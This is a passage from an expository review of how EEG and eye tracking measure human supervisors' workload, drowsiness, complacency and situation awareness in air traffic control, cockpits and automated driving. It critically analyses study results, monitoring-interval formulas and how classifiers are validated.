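| Beta | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| **Theta/alpha ratio** | **0.50** | **1.13** | **0.63** |
| **Engagement index** | **0.22** | **0.29** | **0.12** |

The drowsy operator's ratio of 0.63 is a little higher than the resting operator's 0.50, so read as a measure of load, it would suggest that he is working slightly harder than at rest. If he starts to fall asleep, alpha typically fades while theta remains, which raises the ratio further. With theta at 12 and alpha at 6, his ratio would be 2.0, well above the busy operator's. A system that used the ratio to decide when to take work away from overloaded operators would then take work away from him as well.

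In this example, the ratio does not distinguish the busy operator from the drowsy one, but alpha alone does. Compared with rest, alpha has fallen in the busy operator and risen in the drowsy one. Alpha alone does not distinguish them at the onset of sleep, when it is low again, or in people whose alpha rises under load, as it did in the experiment by Puma and colleagues.

Beta can also help, because in the table it rises with work and falls with drowsiness. The drowsy operator's engagement index is therefore clearly lower than the resting operator's. But frontal beta rose in the students whose vigilance was fading. If the drowsy operator's beta also rose, to 6, his engagement index would be 6 / 26, or 0.23, almost the same as at rest.

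Eyelid closure is probably the most useful additional measure, because hard mental work does not make people's eyes close. It is commonly measured as the share of time during which the eyelids cover at least 80 percent of the pupil. An eye tracker can record this without extra equipment, but looking down at a keyboard also lowers the eyelids. If the light is steady, pupil size can also help distinguish fatigue from effort, since effort widens the pupil and fatigue narrows it. The time of day and the amount of traffic help too. A rising theta/alpha ratio is much more likely to mean drowsiness at four in the morning with traffic thinning out than at noon with traffic building up.

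### Wandering thoughts

None of these additions detects a supervisor who is awake with his eyes open but whose mind is wandering. Mind wandering is common even among professionals. The psychologists Jonathan Schooler and Stephen Casner asked 16 airline pilots to monitor a routine simulated flight in which automation navigated and steered. UC Santa Barbara reported that uninterrupted monitoring drained the pilots, while interruptions relieved the monotony but also caused lapses. The pilots' minds also wandered when neither fatigue nor interruptions were a problem.

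EEG alpha power may rise when a person's attention drifts from the display to their own thoughts, but it can also rise when they are holding several aircraft in memory and working out how to separate them. You cannot tell from band power what a person is thinking about. Researchers usually find out by interrupting people at random to ask, but this ends the train of thought and makes people more vigilant for a while, as the questions in the Munich calibration run were meant to do.

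Researchers can also look for signs that the brain is processing the relevant information, rather than for a general sign of attention. Macquarie University's *Human attention secrets cracked in bid to avoid digital-age disasters* describes a study in which people monitored moving objects for collisions. The researchers could tell from recordings of brain activity when a person's brain lacked the information about a coming collision, which let them begin to predict misses. They had not yet done this in real time. It is also much easier in an experiment where the researchers know exactly which collision is coming. If control-room software could identify the coming collision, it could sound an alarm without measuring the supervisor's brain activity.

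### Does automation make people look less?

Complacency should be easier to detect than mind wandering, because people usually have to look at a display to check it. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper that introduces a questionnaire on the subject, reports that definitions of complacency generally include monitoring less often than is appropriate, but that researchers have often inferred it only from whether, and how quickly, people noticed an automation failure. The paper describes an experiment in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the task by hand.

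Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, found a similar drawback among experienced air traffic controllers. The controllers worked in a simulation of a future system in which pilots would share responsibility for decisions, and they had an aid that warned of conflicts between aircraft. When the aid was reliable, they performed better and had a lower workload. When it was inaccurate, they were worse at detecting a particular conflict than they were without it.

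A controller may miss a conflict because he stopped searching the radar picture, or because he looked at both aircraft and assumed that the aid would have warned him. Gaze recordings can distinguish these cases. How soon a controller looks at a change is a better measure of vigilance than how much he looks. In the Munich simulation, controllers made significantly more fixations under constant high automation than when the automation adapted to them. The fixation count alone would have suggested closer monitoring, but they were slower to look at new aircraft.

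Automation can also draw looks away from the underlying data by giving people something else to look at. Lundberg, Johansson and colleagues (2014), in *The Use of Conflict Detection Tools in Air Traffic Management*, used eye tracking to help explain real cases in 2011 and 2012 in which aircraft over Sweden came too close together. The conflict detection tool had worked as designed. The study suggests that controllers may examine the tool's possible conflicts at the expense of searching for conflicts themselves. A controller doing this is hardly complacent in the everyday sense, because his eyes are fully occupied, and eye tracking would record a great deal of checking in an area of interest drawn around the tool.

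Researchers also use gaze to measure trust. According to the review *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, the more often people look at what the automation is doing, the less they are thought to trust it. The review adds that these looks reflect a person's level of trust only when trust is at issue. A controller, for example, may look at the landing sequence just to find the next call sign. Measures based on the pattern of eye movements have given inconsistent results.

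Gaze patterns may work better for recognising when a person is out of the loop. Lyu (2025), in *Visual Attention-based Pilots' Status Monitoring and Performance Enhancement*, recorded which cockpit instruments people looked at in a flight simulator, in what order and for how long. Software then searched for readable rules that distinguished pilots who were out of the loop from those who were not. The method reached an F1 score of about 0.8. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of alarms that are right and the share of real cases that are caught, so a method that managed 80 percent on both would score 0.8. An instructor can read the rules to check whether an alarm makes sense, for example because the pilot has not looked at the speed for a long time.

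All these methods measure where people look, but a person can look straight at a warning without taking it in. Li, Li and Lyu (2025), in *Tracking the Unseen and Unaware*, used gaze data to sort controllers' responses to warnings into four types, with 80 percent precision.

### How often should a supervisor look?

The psychologist Neville Moray and the engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to researchers treating a missed failure as proof of complacency. A person with several displays cannot watch all of them all the time, so it is rational to look rarely at one that is almost always right. Even someone who divides their attention perfectly will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure occurs. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often the person should have looked and show that they looked less often.

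The sampling theorem can provide a standard for how often a supervisor should look at a reading that changes continuously. A signal whose fastest variation is W cycles per second can be reconstructed from samples taken at least 2W times a second. If an aircraft's altitude wavers no faster than once every 20 seconds, a look every 10 seconds is enough to follow it. Since the 1960s, researchers have compared this rule with how often people look at dials. People look more often at dials that change faster, but they also favour dials that are conspicuous or need little eye movement to reach.

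For failures that happen at random, the standard depends on how often they happen and what they cost. Suppose that a supervisor looks at the automation every T minutes. Each look costs c, because it takes time from other work. Failures occur at an average rate of λ per minute, and each costs k for every minute that it goes unnoticed. A failure is equally likely to start at any point between two looks, so it goes unnoticed for T/2 minutes on average. The total cost per minute is

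C(T) = c/T + λkT/2.

Looking more often raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is lowest when

T = √(2c / (λk)).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the arrival manager fails once in 100 hours, and that a minute of unnoticed failure is as bad as having to make 3,000 checks. The controller should check it every 2 minutes. If it failed once in 10 hours, he should check every 38 seconds. Ten times as many failures justify only about three times as many checks, because the best checking rate rises with the square root of the failure rate.

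Gouraud and colleagues mention systems that fail once in 10 million hours of use, whose operators tend to underestimate the chance of an error. At that failure rate and the same cost, the best interval between checks would be about ten and a half hours, longer than a shift. Checking every 2 minutes would be worthwhile only if a minute of unnoticed failure cost as much as 300 million looks. A failure that could bring down an airliner may well cost that much, so the judgment of whether attention has lapsed can depend entirely on the cost that the researcher enters.

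A deadline changes the answer. Suppose that a failure does no harm if the supervisor notices it within D minutes, but costs L if he does not. If he looks every T minutes, and T is longer than D, he misses a share 1 − D/T of the failures. His total cost per minute is then

C(T) = c/T + λL(1 − D/T) = λL + (c − λLD)/T.

Let λ be the failure rate, L the loss from a missed failure, D the number of minutes in which a failure must be caught, and c the burden of one look, in the same units as L. If λLD is greater than c, the supervisor does better by looking more often, up to once every D minutes, which catches every failure. If λLD is less than c, the supervisor does best not to look at all. With one failure in 100 hours and a deadline of one minute, looking is worthwhile only if a missed failure is worse than the burden of 6,000 looks. If a missed failure is as bad as a million looks, the supervisor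 should look every minute, even if the system fails once in 100 hours rather than once in 10.

With a deadline, then, the best rate of checking may not depend on reliability. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* similarly concludes that, in a flight simulation where automation handled one of several tasks, the best way to divide attention did not depend on how reliable the automation was. The paper then applies its model to data from an earlier experiment. People with constantly reliable automation had divided their attention less efficiently than was optimal under the model. That alone would suggest complacency, but they became more efficient over time. Complacency should have made their monitoring worse as their trust grew, so the paper concludes that it does not explain their poor performance.

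An eye tracker can supply only one of the numbers in such a calculation, the interval the supervisor leaves between looks. The failure rate has to come from another source, and for new automation nobody may know it. Even after 300 hours without a failure, a supervisor cannot rule out, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, that the system fails once in 100 hours. By the first formula and the invented costs above, he should keep checking every 2 minutes to be safe, even if that has come to feel unnecessary.

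## Does looking at a display show that the supervisor understands the situation?

A controller can check the landing sequence at the calculated interval of two minutes and take in nothing. If he never looks at the label of an aircraft that is flying too fast, he probably doesn't know its speed. If he does look, he may know the speed, but the eye-tracking recording is weak evidence that he understands the problem or foresees where it will lead, which are the second and third levels of situation awareness.

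### What a missing look shows

Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, describe neglect latency, the time a person goes without looking at a particular display. They link long neglect to several airline accidents, including Turkish Airlines flight 1951, whose crew lost track of falling airspeed on approach. Going thirty seconds without looking at the airspeed matters much more just before landing than in steady cruise.

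A supervisor who has not looked directly at something may still know about it. Pilots can notice movement in their peripheral vision, such as a fast-scrolling altitude scale or the other pilot reaching for a lever. An air traffic controller may hear an aircraft's speed over the radio.

Schwerd and Schulte, in *Triggering Cockpit Alerts Using an Eye-Tracking-Based Measure of Monitoring Performance*, turn neglect into a running score. Their software stores the value that each instrument showed when the pilot last looked at it, and compares it with the current value. The score, which they call awareness deviation, is

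AD = 1 − e^(−|d| / c),

where d is the difference between the two values and c is a difference that would be substantial for the task. With c set at 30 knots, a pilot who last saw a speed of 300 knots has a score of 0 while the speed stays there, 0.39 when it reaches 315 and 0.63 when it reaches 330. The score then levels off towards 1, because a pilot who is wrong by 100 knots is hardly worse informed than one who is wrong by 90.

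The score covers only the first level of awareness, and it can be too high or too low. Schwerd and Schulte count every look within two degrees of an instrument as a successful reading, and accept that some of these looks will be blank stares. The score also treats the last value a pilot saw as what he believes now, which underrates pilots who estimate how the value has changed since they looked. A pilot who saw 10,300 feet during a steady descent of 1,500 feet a minute can work out that he is at about 9,800 feet twenty seconds later. The software would record a gap of 500 feet between his belief and his actual altitude, although he knows his altitude well enough not to look.

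### Pilots who looked at the wrong mode

A cockpit study that Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens published in 2007 shows that looking at a display does little to guarantee that a pilot understands the situation. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes the set-up. Ten captains and ten first officers who flew the Boeing 747-400 for two US airlines each flew a one-hour simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles. During the flight, the researchers sometimes put the automation into an unsuitable mode or artificially changed the mode label. They tracked the pilots' gaze, recorded what they did, and afterwards tested their knowledge of the automation.

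The pilots watched basic readings such as speed and altitude much more than the labels that showed what the automation was doing. They often failed to check a mode they had just selected, or to notice when the automation changed mode by itself.

In one event, the researchers put the aircraft into a mode called VNAV ALT during cruise. In this mode, unlike in VNAV PTH, the aircraft does not start its descent at the planned point. Only four of the 20 pilots made sure the aircraft was in the right mode in time. Mumaw and Billman report that nine of the other 16 looked at the VNAV ALT label and did nothing about it. The remaining seven apparently never looked. If the four who acted had all looked at the label, then nine of the 13 pilots who looked, or about two-thirds, failed to act.

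Many of the pilots were surprised when the aircraft did not descend, so they had not left the mode unchanged on purpose. Some may have looked at the label without registering its last three letters, a failure at the first level. Others may have read it correctly without knowing what VNAV ALT would do at the planned point of descent, a failure at the second. The study did find gaps in the pilots' knowledge of complex modes. A more noticeable label would help with the first failure and training would help with the second, but the eye tracker cannot show which one occurred because it records the same look in both cases.

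Mumaw and Billman recommend combining gaze with other evidence, such as what pilots say aloud, what they know about the automation's modes and, above all, whether they take the right action. A correct action usually means that the pilot noticed and understood what was needed. This approach works well in a simulator, where the researcher can arrange events that require action. It is harder to use in a quiet control room, where the supervisor has almost nothing to do and the researcher therefore has few actions to assess.

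### Looking without noticing

Someone looking at a display can fail to notice something in plain view because their attention is on something else, which is called inattentional blindness. In a 1999 experiment, Simons and Chabris asked people to follow one part of the action in a video. Almost half failed to notice an unexpected event in the same place, such as a person in a gorilla suit walking through.

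People tend to see what they expect to see, which makes looking at a display a weaker sign that they understand the situation. Before Spanair flight 5022 crashed, the crew visually checked the flaps, the wing surfaces that an aircraft extends for take-off, but did not notice that their setting was wrong. Mumaw and Billman also describe accidents in which a disoriented pilot kept pushing the nose down while an alarm called out "terrain", in some cases for as long as ten seconds. These pilots apparently did not register the warning, even though it was loud and relevant.

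EEG could in principle help show whether a look registered. A researcher can align the EEG with the moment the gaze lands on an object, as others do with tones or blinks, and measure the response of the visual areas at the back of the head. Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, calculated such responses for people flying a simulated aircraft. They had to average over many looks to get a usable signal, so the method describes how a person was processing looks over a couple of minutes and cannot show whether the one look at VNAV ALT registered.

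### Drivers who hit what they were looking at

A person can also notice the right thing but misjudge what will happen next. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), 106 Volvo employees supervised a car that steered itself and followed another car around a test track. After 30 minutes, the car ahead suddenly swerved around an obstacle, either a balloon shaped like a car or a full garbage bag, leaving the supervising driver about three seconds to react. For the first 30 drivers, their car braked by itself. For the other 76, it did nothing, and 21 of them (28 percent) hit the obstacle.

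The car displayed a message if any of these 76 drivers looked away for too long. Sixty of them had been told, in half an hour of training, that the system did not detect objects on the road. Half of those 60 were also reminded to keep their hands on the wheel. Nine of these 30 still crashed, and most of the nine had held the wheel in the final seconds.

The researchers judged from video whether each driver was looking ahead, which is less precise than eye tracking. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2020), which reanalysed the same 76 drives, counted any look through the windscreen in the direction of travel as looking ahead. In the last three seconds the obstacle was straight ahead, so a driver watching the road would have had it near the centre of their gaze. It had also been briefly visible earlier, from about 200 metres away. Ten of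 the 21 drivers who crashed reported that they had not seen it then, although they had been looking ahead. They may have been unable to make it out, because a bag half a metre wide spans only 0.14 degrees at that distance.

Drivers who looked away were still more likely to crash. Among the 60 trained drivers, 38 percent of those who crashed (about six of 16) looked away at some point in the final five seconds, compared with 7 percent of those who did not crash (about three of 44). So about two thirds of the drivers who looked away crashed (six of nine), but so did about a fifth of those who kept their eyes on the road (ten of 51).

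According to Pipkorn and colleagues, 95 percent of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to act. They rated their trust in the car's ability to handle the obstacle at 6.2 out of 7 on average, against 3.8 for the drivers who avoided it. Victor and colleagues argue that the drivers who crashed were attending to the obstacle but predicting wrongly, which is a failure at the third level, not inattentional blindness. The failure is hard to correct in time because, at 70 kilometres an hour, a driver who waits two seconds to see whether the car will steer has one second left, or about 19 metres, to do it himself.

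One bad experience did not reliably change what the drivers expected. Sixteen of them saw the car drift into the next lane halfway through the drive, and six of those did nothing about it. Five of the 16 hit the garbage bag a quarter of an hour later.

However, the drivers rated their trust after the event, and those who had just failed to steer may have used trust to explain why. They also knew that they were on a test track with researchers in the car, and some remarked that hitting the object would probably not have been dangerous, so part of their trust may have been in the experimenters. But a driving simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, found a similar gap between looking and acting. People supervising a car that steered and controlled its own speed generally looked at hazards as early as people driving by hand, but took longer to begin a manoeuvre.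 Some of that delay may be the time it takes to get hands back to the wheel, but probably not all of it, because requiring drivers on the test track to hold the wheel did not make them respond earlier.

Gaze over a longer period may reveal a wrong expectation better than gaze at the moment of danger. In *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, Tivesten, Victor and colleagues looked for warning signs in drivers' behaviour during the half hour before the obstacle appeared. The three they found were looking at the road too little, keeping the gaze unusually concentrated on the centre of the road, and responding slowly to reminders. Of the drivers who crashed, 70 percent showed the first sign. They propose an algorithm that a car with an eye tracker could run during the drive. Its usefulness would depend on how often drivers who would have reacted in time show the same signs, which the 70 percent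 figure does not measure.

### Scoring looks against what is happening

A look is easier to interpret if the researcher knows what was worth looking at. Driving researchers have used a scene in which a moped rider is about to pass a parked sports car that has a driver inside and its front wheels turned towards the road. Someone who looks at the sports car before anything has happened probably foresees that it may pull out, so the look is evidence of the third level of awareness. An air traffic controller's looks back and forth between a fast arrival and the aircraft ahead of it may be the same kind of evidence.

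In *Situation awareness based on eye movements in relation to the task environment*, de Winter, Eisma and colleagues (2018) propose using eye movements to measure situation awareness instead of SAGAT, a test that freezes a simulation and asks participants questions. They object, among other things, that SAGAT rewards memorising. People forget details within seconds, and someone with a good display has little reason to remember what it shows. In one planning task, scores fell when people were given richer means of communication than voice alone, so a designer who relied on the scores would have removed the better equipment.

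De Winter and colleagues tested their idea with 86 students, who each watched seven 90-second videos of six dials. The pointers moved at random, each at its own pace, and the students had to press the space bar whenever a pointer crossed a marked line. A crossing counted as looked at if the student's gaze was on that dial within half a second of it, and as detected if the student pressed the bar in that time. After each video, the screen went blank and the student drew where the pointers had been.

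| Where the student was looking | Crossings | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| At the dial | 34,284 | 61 percent |
| Elsewhere | 18,343 | 28 percent |

For individual crossings, the correlation between looking and detection was 0.31. Across students, the correlation between the share of crossings looked at and the share detected was 0.78. Students' scores on the drawings correlated with detection much more weakly, at 0.20. The drawings showed the pointer on the correct side of the line 58 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent.

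The 0.78 is based on each student's results over about 600 crossings, so chance hits and misses largely averaged out. The 0.31 is the relevant figure for judging whether a controller has noticed something just now. It is still hard to interpret, because there was about one crossing a second and students had a single key for all six dials. A press meant for one dial could count as detecting a crossing on another, which may explain many of the 28 percent detected without a look.

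The comparison with the drawings is also weaker evidence against SAGAT than it seems. With 42 dials and an average score of 58 percent, luck alone would give the students' scores a standard deviation of about 7.6 percentage points. The actual standard deviation was 8.6. On this rough calculation, only about a fifth of the variance reflected real differences between students, so the scores could not have a correlation much above 0.46 with any other measure. Random dials are also hard to remember because they mean nothing. Other experiments have found higher correlations between SAGAT scores and performance, including 0.44 among 190 people in a simple driving simulator, though several found no significant relation.

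Task load can hardly explain the dial results, because every video had the same six pointer speeds. Alertness could explain them, because an alert student both looks more and presses more. But the study measured whether students detected a crossing, and the task gave them nothing to understand or foresee. When students guessed which dial they would respond to next, they were right 17.1 percent of the time, against 16.7 percent by chance. The experiment therefore supports gaze as a measure of only the first level of awareness. De Winter and colleagues call for tests in complex supervisory tasks and acknowledge that people sometimes look without seeing.

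### Can sensors predict the score on an awareness test?

Other researchers still treat the questions as the true measure of awareness, but try to predict the answers from sensors. Smith and colleagues mention a 2023 study by Li, Ng and colleagues that used EEG and eye tracking to classify awareness as high or low during simple air traffic control tasks. Its title, *Recognising situation awareness associated with different workloads*, suggests that awareness may be hard to separate from workload. If low awareness mostly occurs when the work is hard, a classifier can do well by detecting hard work, but it will fail when a supervisor is relaxed and misunderstands the situation.

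Smith and colleagues had 31 people do a version of NASA's cockpit-like test battery for 24 minutes, with an autopilot that could fail and fuel pumps that depended on other systems. Participants wore EEG electrodes, eye-tracking glasses, and sensors for blood oxygen in the frontal cortex, heart activity, breathing and skin conductance. The researchers froze the task 12 times and asked 18 yes-or-no questions each time, six for each level of awareness. They adjusted the scores for question difficulty and averaged each score with the ones before and after it.

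To judge the predictions they used

Q² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average score),

calculated on data that they had not used to build the model. A perfect prediction gives 1, and always predicting the average gives about 0.

| Sensors and method | Perceiving | Understanding | Foreseeing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six, one model | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
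| All six, one model per sensor, then combined | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| EEG and eye tracking only, combined the same way | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.48 |

The single model's predictions of the total score were off by 0.61 standard deviations on average. If the scores follow a bell curve, guessing the mean score every time would give an average error of about 0.80, so using the sensor data reduced the error by roughly a quarter. None of 50 models built on shuffled scores did as well. Smith and colleagues conclude that the signals carry real information but may not yet be accurate enough to use during operations.

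A look is most ambiguous as a sign of understanding, and the result for this level ranged from nothing to 0.29 depending on how the researchers combined the sensors. The questions also did not separate the levels cleanly. The researchers counted asking whether a warning light was red or green as a test of perceiving, and asking whether the same light was normal as a test of understanding.

The sensors could have been measuring workload. Smith and colleagues made some trials twice as eventful as others to produce a range of awareness scores. They also measured workload, but the paper does not report those results, so it does not show whether the predictions would hold among equally busy trials.

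Still, momentary workload is unlikely to explain everything. The sensor readings came from the middle of three trials, while the score to be predicted was an average over all three. If the number of events varied independently from trial to trial, the load in the middle trial could account for at most a third of the variation in that average, even if awareness depended only on load. EEG and eye tracking reached 0.48, so some of what they detected must have lasted for several trials or differed between people.

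That could be a lasting difference in awareness, or it could be the person's identity. Every participant contributed to both the training and the test data, so if someone with unusually wide pupils also answered well throughout, a model could learn that wide pupils go with good answers without tracking awareness. Shuffling the scores would also destroy this link unless the researchers shuffled only within each person, so beating the shuffled models does not rule out this explanation. As a partial safeguard, the researchers rejected models that fitted much worse when they left out a whole participant.

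The wider literature on combining eye tracking and EEG is of little help with this question. *Combining EEG and eye-tracking for cognitive and physiological states monitoring* (Rivas-Vidal, Calvo Cordoba and colleagues, 2026) is a systematic review presented as a contribution to monitoring situation awareness. From 581 search results, the reviewers selected 47 studies that recorded both signals at once. They searched for stress, vigilance, sleep, drowsiness, fatigue, workload and mind wandering, but not for awareness itself. They reason that these states affect how well people perceive. The review therefore concerns conditions for perception, the first level of awareness, and does not cover whether a person has understood what is on the display.

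In these studies, classifiers that used both EEG and eye tracking were generally more accurate than those that used only one. Fatigue, workload and stress produced overlapping patterns, but using both signals helped to tell them apart. Some studies also took their labels from the physiological signals themselves, so their classifiers learned to predict one reading from another.

A fairer test of the sensors would keep the workload the same and vary only what people understand. The wrong-mode scenario in the 747 simulator comes close, because every pilot was cruising with the same label on the display. EEG would have to distinguish pilots who read VNAV ALT and realised that the aircraft would not descend from pilots who read it without realising this.

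## Do the readings hold for new people, other days and real workplaces?

In the awareness experiment by Smith and colleagues, every participant supplied both training and test data. Researchers often test workload classifiers this way, and the accuracy they report depends heavily on how closely the test data resemble the training data. A control room would need a harder test, because a classifier calibrated on a controller one day has to work the next, when the EEG cap sits slightly differently. A product for many control centres also has to work on people it has never recorded.

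### How the split of the data decides the accuracy

EEG recordings made close together in time share slow drifts, changes in electrode contact and the background state of the brain, as well as the person's mental state (*Best Practices in EEG Analysis*, 2026). Suppose a researcher records a controller's EEG during ten minutes of easy traffic and then ten minutes of hard traffic, cuts both recordings into two-second windows, and sets aside a random tenth of the windows for testing. Nearly every test window then has a training window next to it. If an electrode dried out a little between the two recordings, the classifier can use that change to identify which recording a window came from, and therefore its label. It could score well even if the traffic had no effect on the controller's brain.

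*CoupleFlow* (2026) measures this error in a related problem, using EEG to identify which side a listener is attending to. Putting windows from the same trial in both the training and test sets inflated accuracy by 16.7 to 31.5 percentage points. The listener attended to the same side throughout a trial, so a classifier could give the right answer just by recognising the trial. Many workload experiments have the same structure, with one continuous recording for each level of difficulty.

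The error can also be small. *fNIRSAtlas* (2026) covers classifiers that use near-infrared measurements of blood oxygen in the brain. Testing on consecutive blocks of trials instead of shuffled ones lowered accuracy by only about one point on average, and most of that drop came from four tasks. But the shuffling kept each trial whole, so no trial was split between the training and test data. In two tasks the classes also differed between recording sessions, which splitting the data into blocks does not fix.

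A classifier can also score well by recognising individuals if the same people appear in both the training and test data. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) shows this with 20 EEG-like samples from each of 30 people. The classifier reached 97.0 percent accuracy because it recognised each person and reused that person's label. In most workload experiments everyone does both the easy and the hard task, so recognising the person does not reveal the label. It still helps, because the classifier can learn what is normal for each person, which it cannot do for someone who is not in the training data.

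### Six classifiers and their tests

Recent studies differ widely in how different their test data are from their training data. For *EveLoad* (2026), Lu, Guan and colleagues filmed the eyes of 20 people with an event camera, which records only changes in brightness. For *FOCUS* (2026), Kyprakis, Gkikas and colleagues used EEG from 11 people who did easy and hard versions of a reasoning test, number problems and a video game. For *Cognitive Load Estimation Using Brain Foundation Models and Interpretability for BCIs* (2026), Shama, Emmanouilidou and Tashev recorded EEG from 30 people who practised flying in a virtual-reality simulator over five days. *EEG-Driven Decoding Framework for Passenger Hazard Perception in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2026) is about recognising danger, not workload, but it includes a test on a different day.

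Two older studies come closer to real work. Taheri Gorji, Wilson and colleagues recorded ten student pilots in real single-engine aircraft (*Using machine learning methods and EEG to discriminate aircraft pilot cognitive workload*, 2023). Radüntz, Fürstenau and colleagues tested 21 people, mostly air traffic controllers, in a simulator at the German Aerospace Center (*Indexing Mental Workload During Simulated Air Traffic Control Tasks*, 2020).

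| Study | What the classifier had to recognise | Test data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Six levels of load | A random tenth of each person's stimuli | 96.4 percent correct |
| Lu and colleagues | Six levels of load | A random tenth of everybody's stimuli | 96.1 percent correct |
| Taheri Gorji and colleagues | Three levels of load | A tenth of the flight data at a time | 91.7 or 68.3 percent correct, depending on how they chose the features |
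| *EEG-Driven Decoding Framework for Passenger Hazard Perception in Highly Automated Vehicles* | Danger | A session on another day | 77.0 percent at best, averaged over the classes |
| Kyprakis and colleagues | Easy or hard | A new person | 74.8 percent correct |
| Shama and colleagues | A continuous load score | A new person | Correlation of 0.30 at best |
| Radüntz and colleagues | Low, moderate or high load | New people doing a new task | Index rose with traffic overall, but not significantly in nine of the 21 |

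Accuracy falls as the test data become less like the training data. The tasks and the number of workload levels also differ, so the table cannot show how much of the fall is due to how the data were divided between training and testing.

The 96 percent accuracy for eye movements is far above the 17 percent expected from guessing among six levels, but some of it may come from differences other than load. Each person did each level as one sequence of 200 targets, and a random tenth of those targets formed the test, so a small shift of the head between sequences could have identified the level. The levels also looked different, because people followed a green dot at the two lowest and judged letters at the others. The targets changed every 1.5 seconds at the slow levels and every 0.75 seconds at the fast ones, so the pace of the eye movements alone could reveal the speed. Lu and colleagues did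 spread the targets over the same part of the screen at every level, which removes one common shortcut. They also list an earlier experiment with 75 people in which an ordinary camera and a neural network separated two levels of load with 87.5 percent accuracy in new people.

The 74.8 percent reported by Kyprakis and colleagues comes from a stricter test, but it is still somewhat too high because they trained each classifier for 190 rounds and reported the round that worked best on the person held out of training. That person supplied only 24 samples per task. Guessing on 24 samples would average 50 percent, but the best of ten independent rounds of guessing would average about 66 percent, close to the classifier's 67 percent on the reasoning test. The 74.8 percent is based on 72 samples per person, for which the best of ten rounds of guessing would average only about 59 percent, so the classifier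 had probably learned something that applies to new people.

Shama and colleagues tested whether a brain foundation model, a large network trained beforehand on many EEG recordings, would transfer better to new people. Its best correlation with the load score was 0.29. Ordinary band power reached 0.30 when they combined it with a network that follows changes over time. This was the best result in the flight simulator, but it means that the EEG accounted for only 9 percent of the variation in the score. The score was also an indirect measure of load, which a training program calculated from flight data, difficulty and skill. The average score fell from 0.90 to 0.64 over the five days, so some of the correlation may come from other things that changed during the week.

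### EEG in a real aircraft

The student pilots flew a fixed sequence of manoeuvres with a safety pilot beside them. Twenty-four instructors and management pilots rated how demanding each manoeuvre was. Taxiing and straight-and-level flight counted as low load, the top of the climb as medium, and steep turns and a missed approach as high. Software calculated 228 features from two minutes of EEG per manoeuvre, kept 15 and used them to sort the manoeuvres into the three levels.

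The difference between 91.7 and 68.3 percent is a reason for caution, because only the method for choosing those 15 features changed. The two accuracies correspond to 55 and 41 correct answers out of 60, which would fit ten pilots with six manoeuvres each. With 228 features and so few examples, some features will match the labels by luck. *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* therefore advises choosing features afresh within each training portion. Taheri Gorji and colleagues describe choosing them before running the tenfold test, and they do not say whether they kept each pilot's data together. If they did not, the classifier had already been trained on data from every pilot in the test.

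In real flight, changes in load also coincide with movement. A steep turn presses the pilot into the seat, and taxiing shakes the aircraft. Both could add neck and jaw muscle activity to the recording. The study shows that a usable recording is possible in a small aircraft, but the classifier's accuracy is weak evidence that it would recognise load in another pilot or on another flight.

### A laboratory classifier among controllers

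In a harder test than most, Radüntz and colleagues applied their classifier to air traffic controllers without retraining it. They had trained it on 54 other people doing standard laboratory tests. Each controller guided arrivals in eight scenarios over two days, with 25, 35, 45 or 55 aircraft an hour. In half of them, a pilot asked for priority after about eleven minutes because a passenger was sick.

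The classifier worked on new people because it used each person's change in frontal theta and parietal alpha from the first minute of the scenario, rather than raw power. Average theta at Fz rose only from 16.5 to 18.2 between the quietest and the busiest traffic, while the standard deviation between people was about 4, so no single cut-off on raw theta could have worked for everyone.

The index rose with traffic and differed between all traffic levels except 35 and 45 aircraft an hour. Its averages over the first five minutes correlated at 0.67 to 0.81 between scenarios with the same traffic. Some of these paired scenarios took place on different days, so the correlations are good evidence that the index is stable, though lasting differences between people could also produce them.

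The result was less clear for individuals. In the 12 people whose own ratings changed most with traffic, the index responded to both traffic and the priority request. In the other nine, it responded significantly to neither. Radüntz and colleagues conclude that the index follows the workload people feel. The effect of traffic in the nine came close to significance (p = 0.064), so the index may have responded weakly instead of not at all. As with the pupil, a baseline from the first minute would hide any overload already present when the controller took over.

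Other evidence on transfer is mixed. Radüntz and colleagues report that classifiers trained on one task have often failed to separate high from low load in another. They also describe an experiment in which Aricò's group tested twelve trainee controllers on two consecutive days and again after nine days. Keeping only 5 percent of the relevant features helped make the measurement stable between days.

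### How many warnings would be true?

In the earlier control-room example, the controller was overloaded 5 percent of the time, and 30 percent of the sensor's warnings were correct. A detector that correctly classifies only 75 percent of overloaded minutes and 75 percent of other minutes does worse. In an eight-hour shift, it flags 18 of the 24 overloaded minutes and 114 of the 456 others, so only about 14 percent of its warnings are correct. The controller gets a false warning about every four minutes, and the detector misses six minutes of overload.

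For half of its warnings to be true, the detector could wrongly flag only about 4 percent of the normal minutes while catching the same 18 minutes. Overall accuracy can be high despite this problem, since a detector that never gave a warning would be right 95 percent of the time. *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* recommends measures such as balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracies in the two states. A detector that never gave a warning would score 50 percent on that measure.

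Smoothing over time can help a great deal if the errors are independent. Suppose the detector classifies separate two-second windows and warns only when it classifies at least 8 of the last 15 as overloaded. It would flag 98 percent of the overloaded half-minutes and fewer than 2 percent of the others, and about 75 percent of its warnings would be true. But errors tend to cluster. Talking to a pilot for half a minute may disturb the signal in all 15 windows, and the detector may spend a whole shift misreading a controller with unusual alpha activity. If all 15 windows were always right or wrong together, smoothing would leave the share of true warnings at 14 percent.

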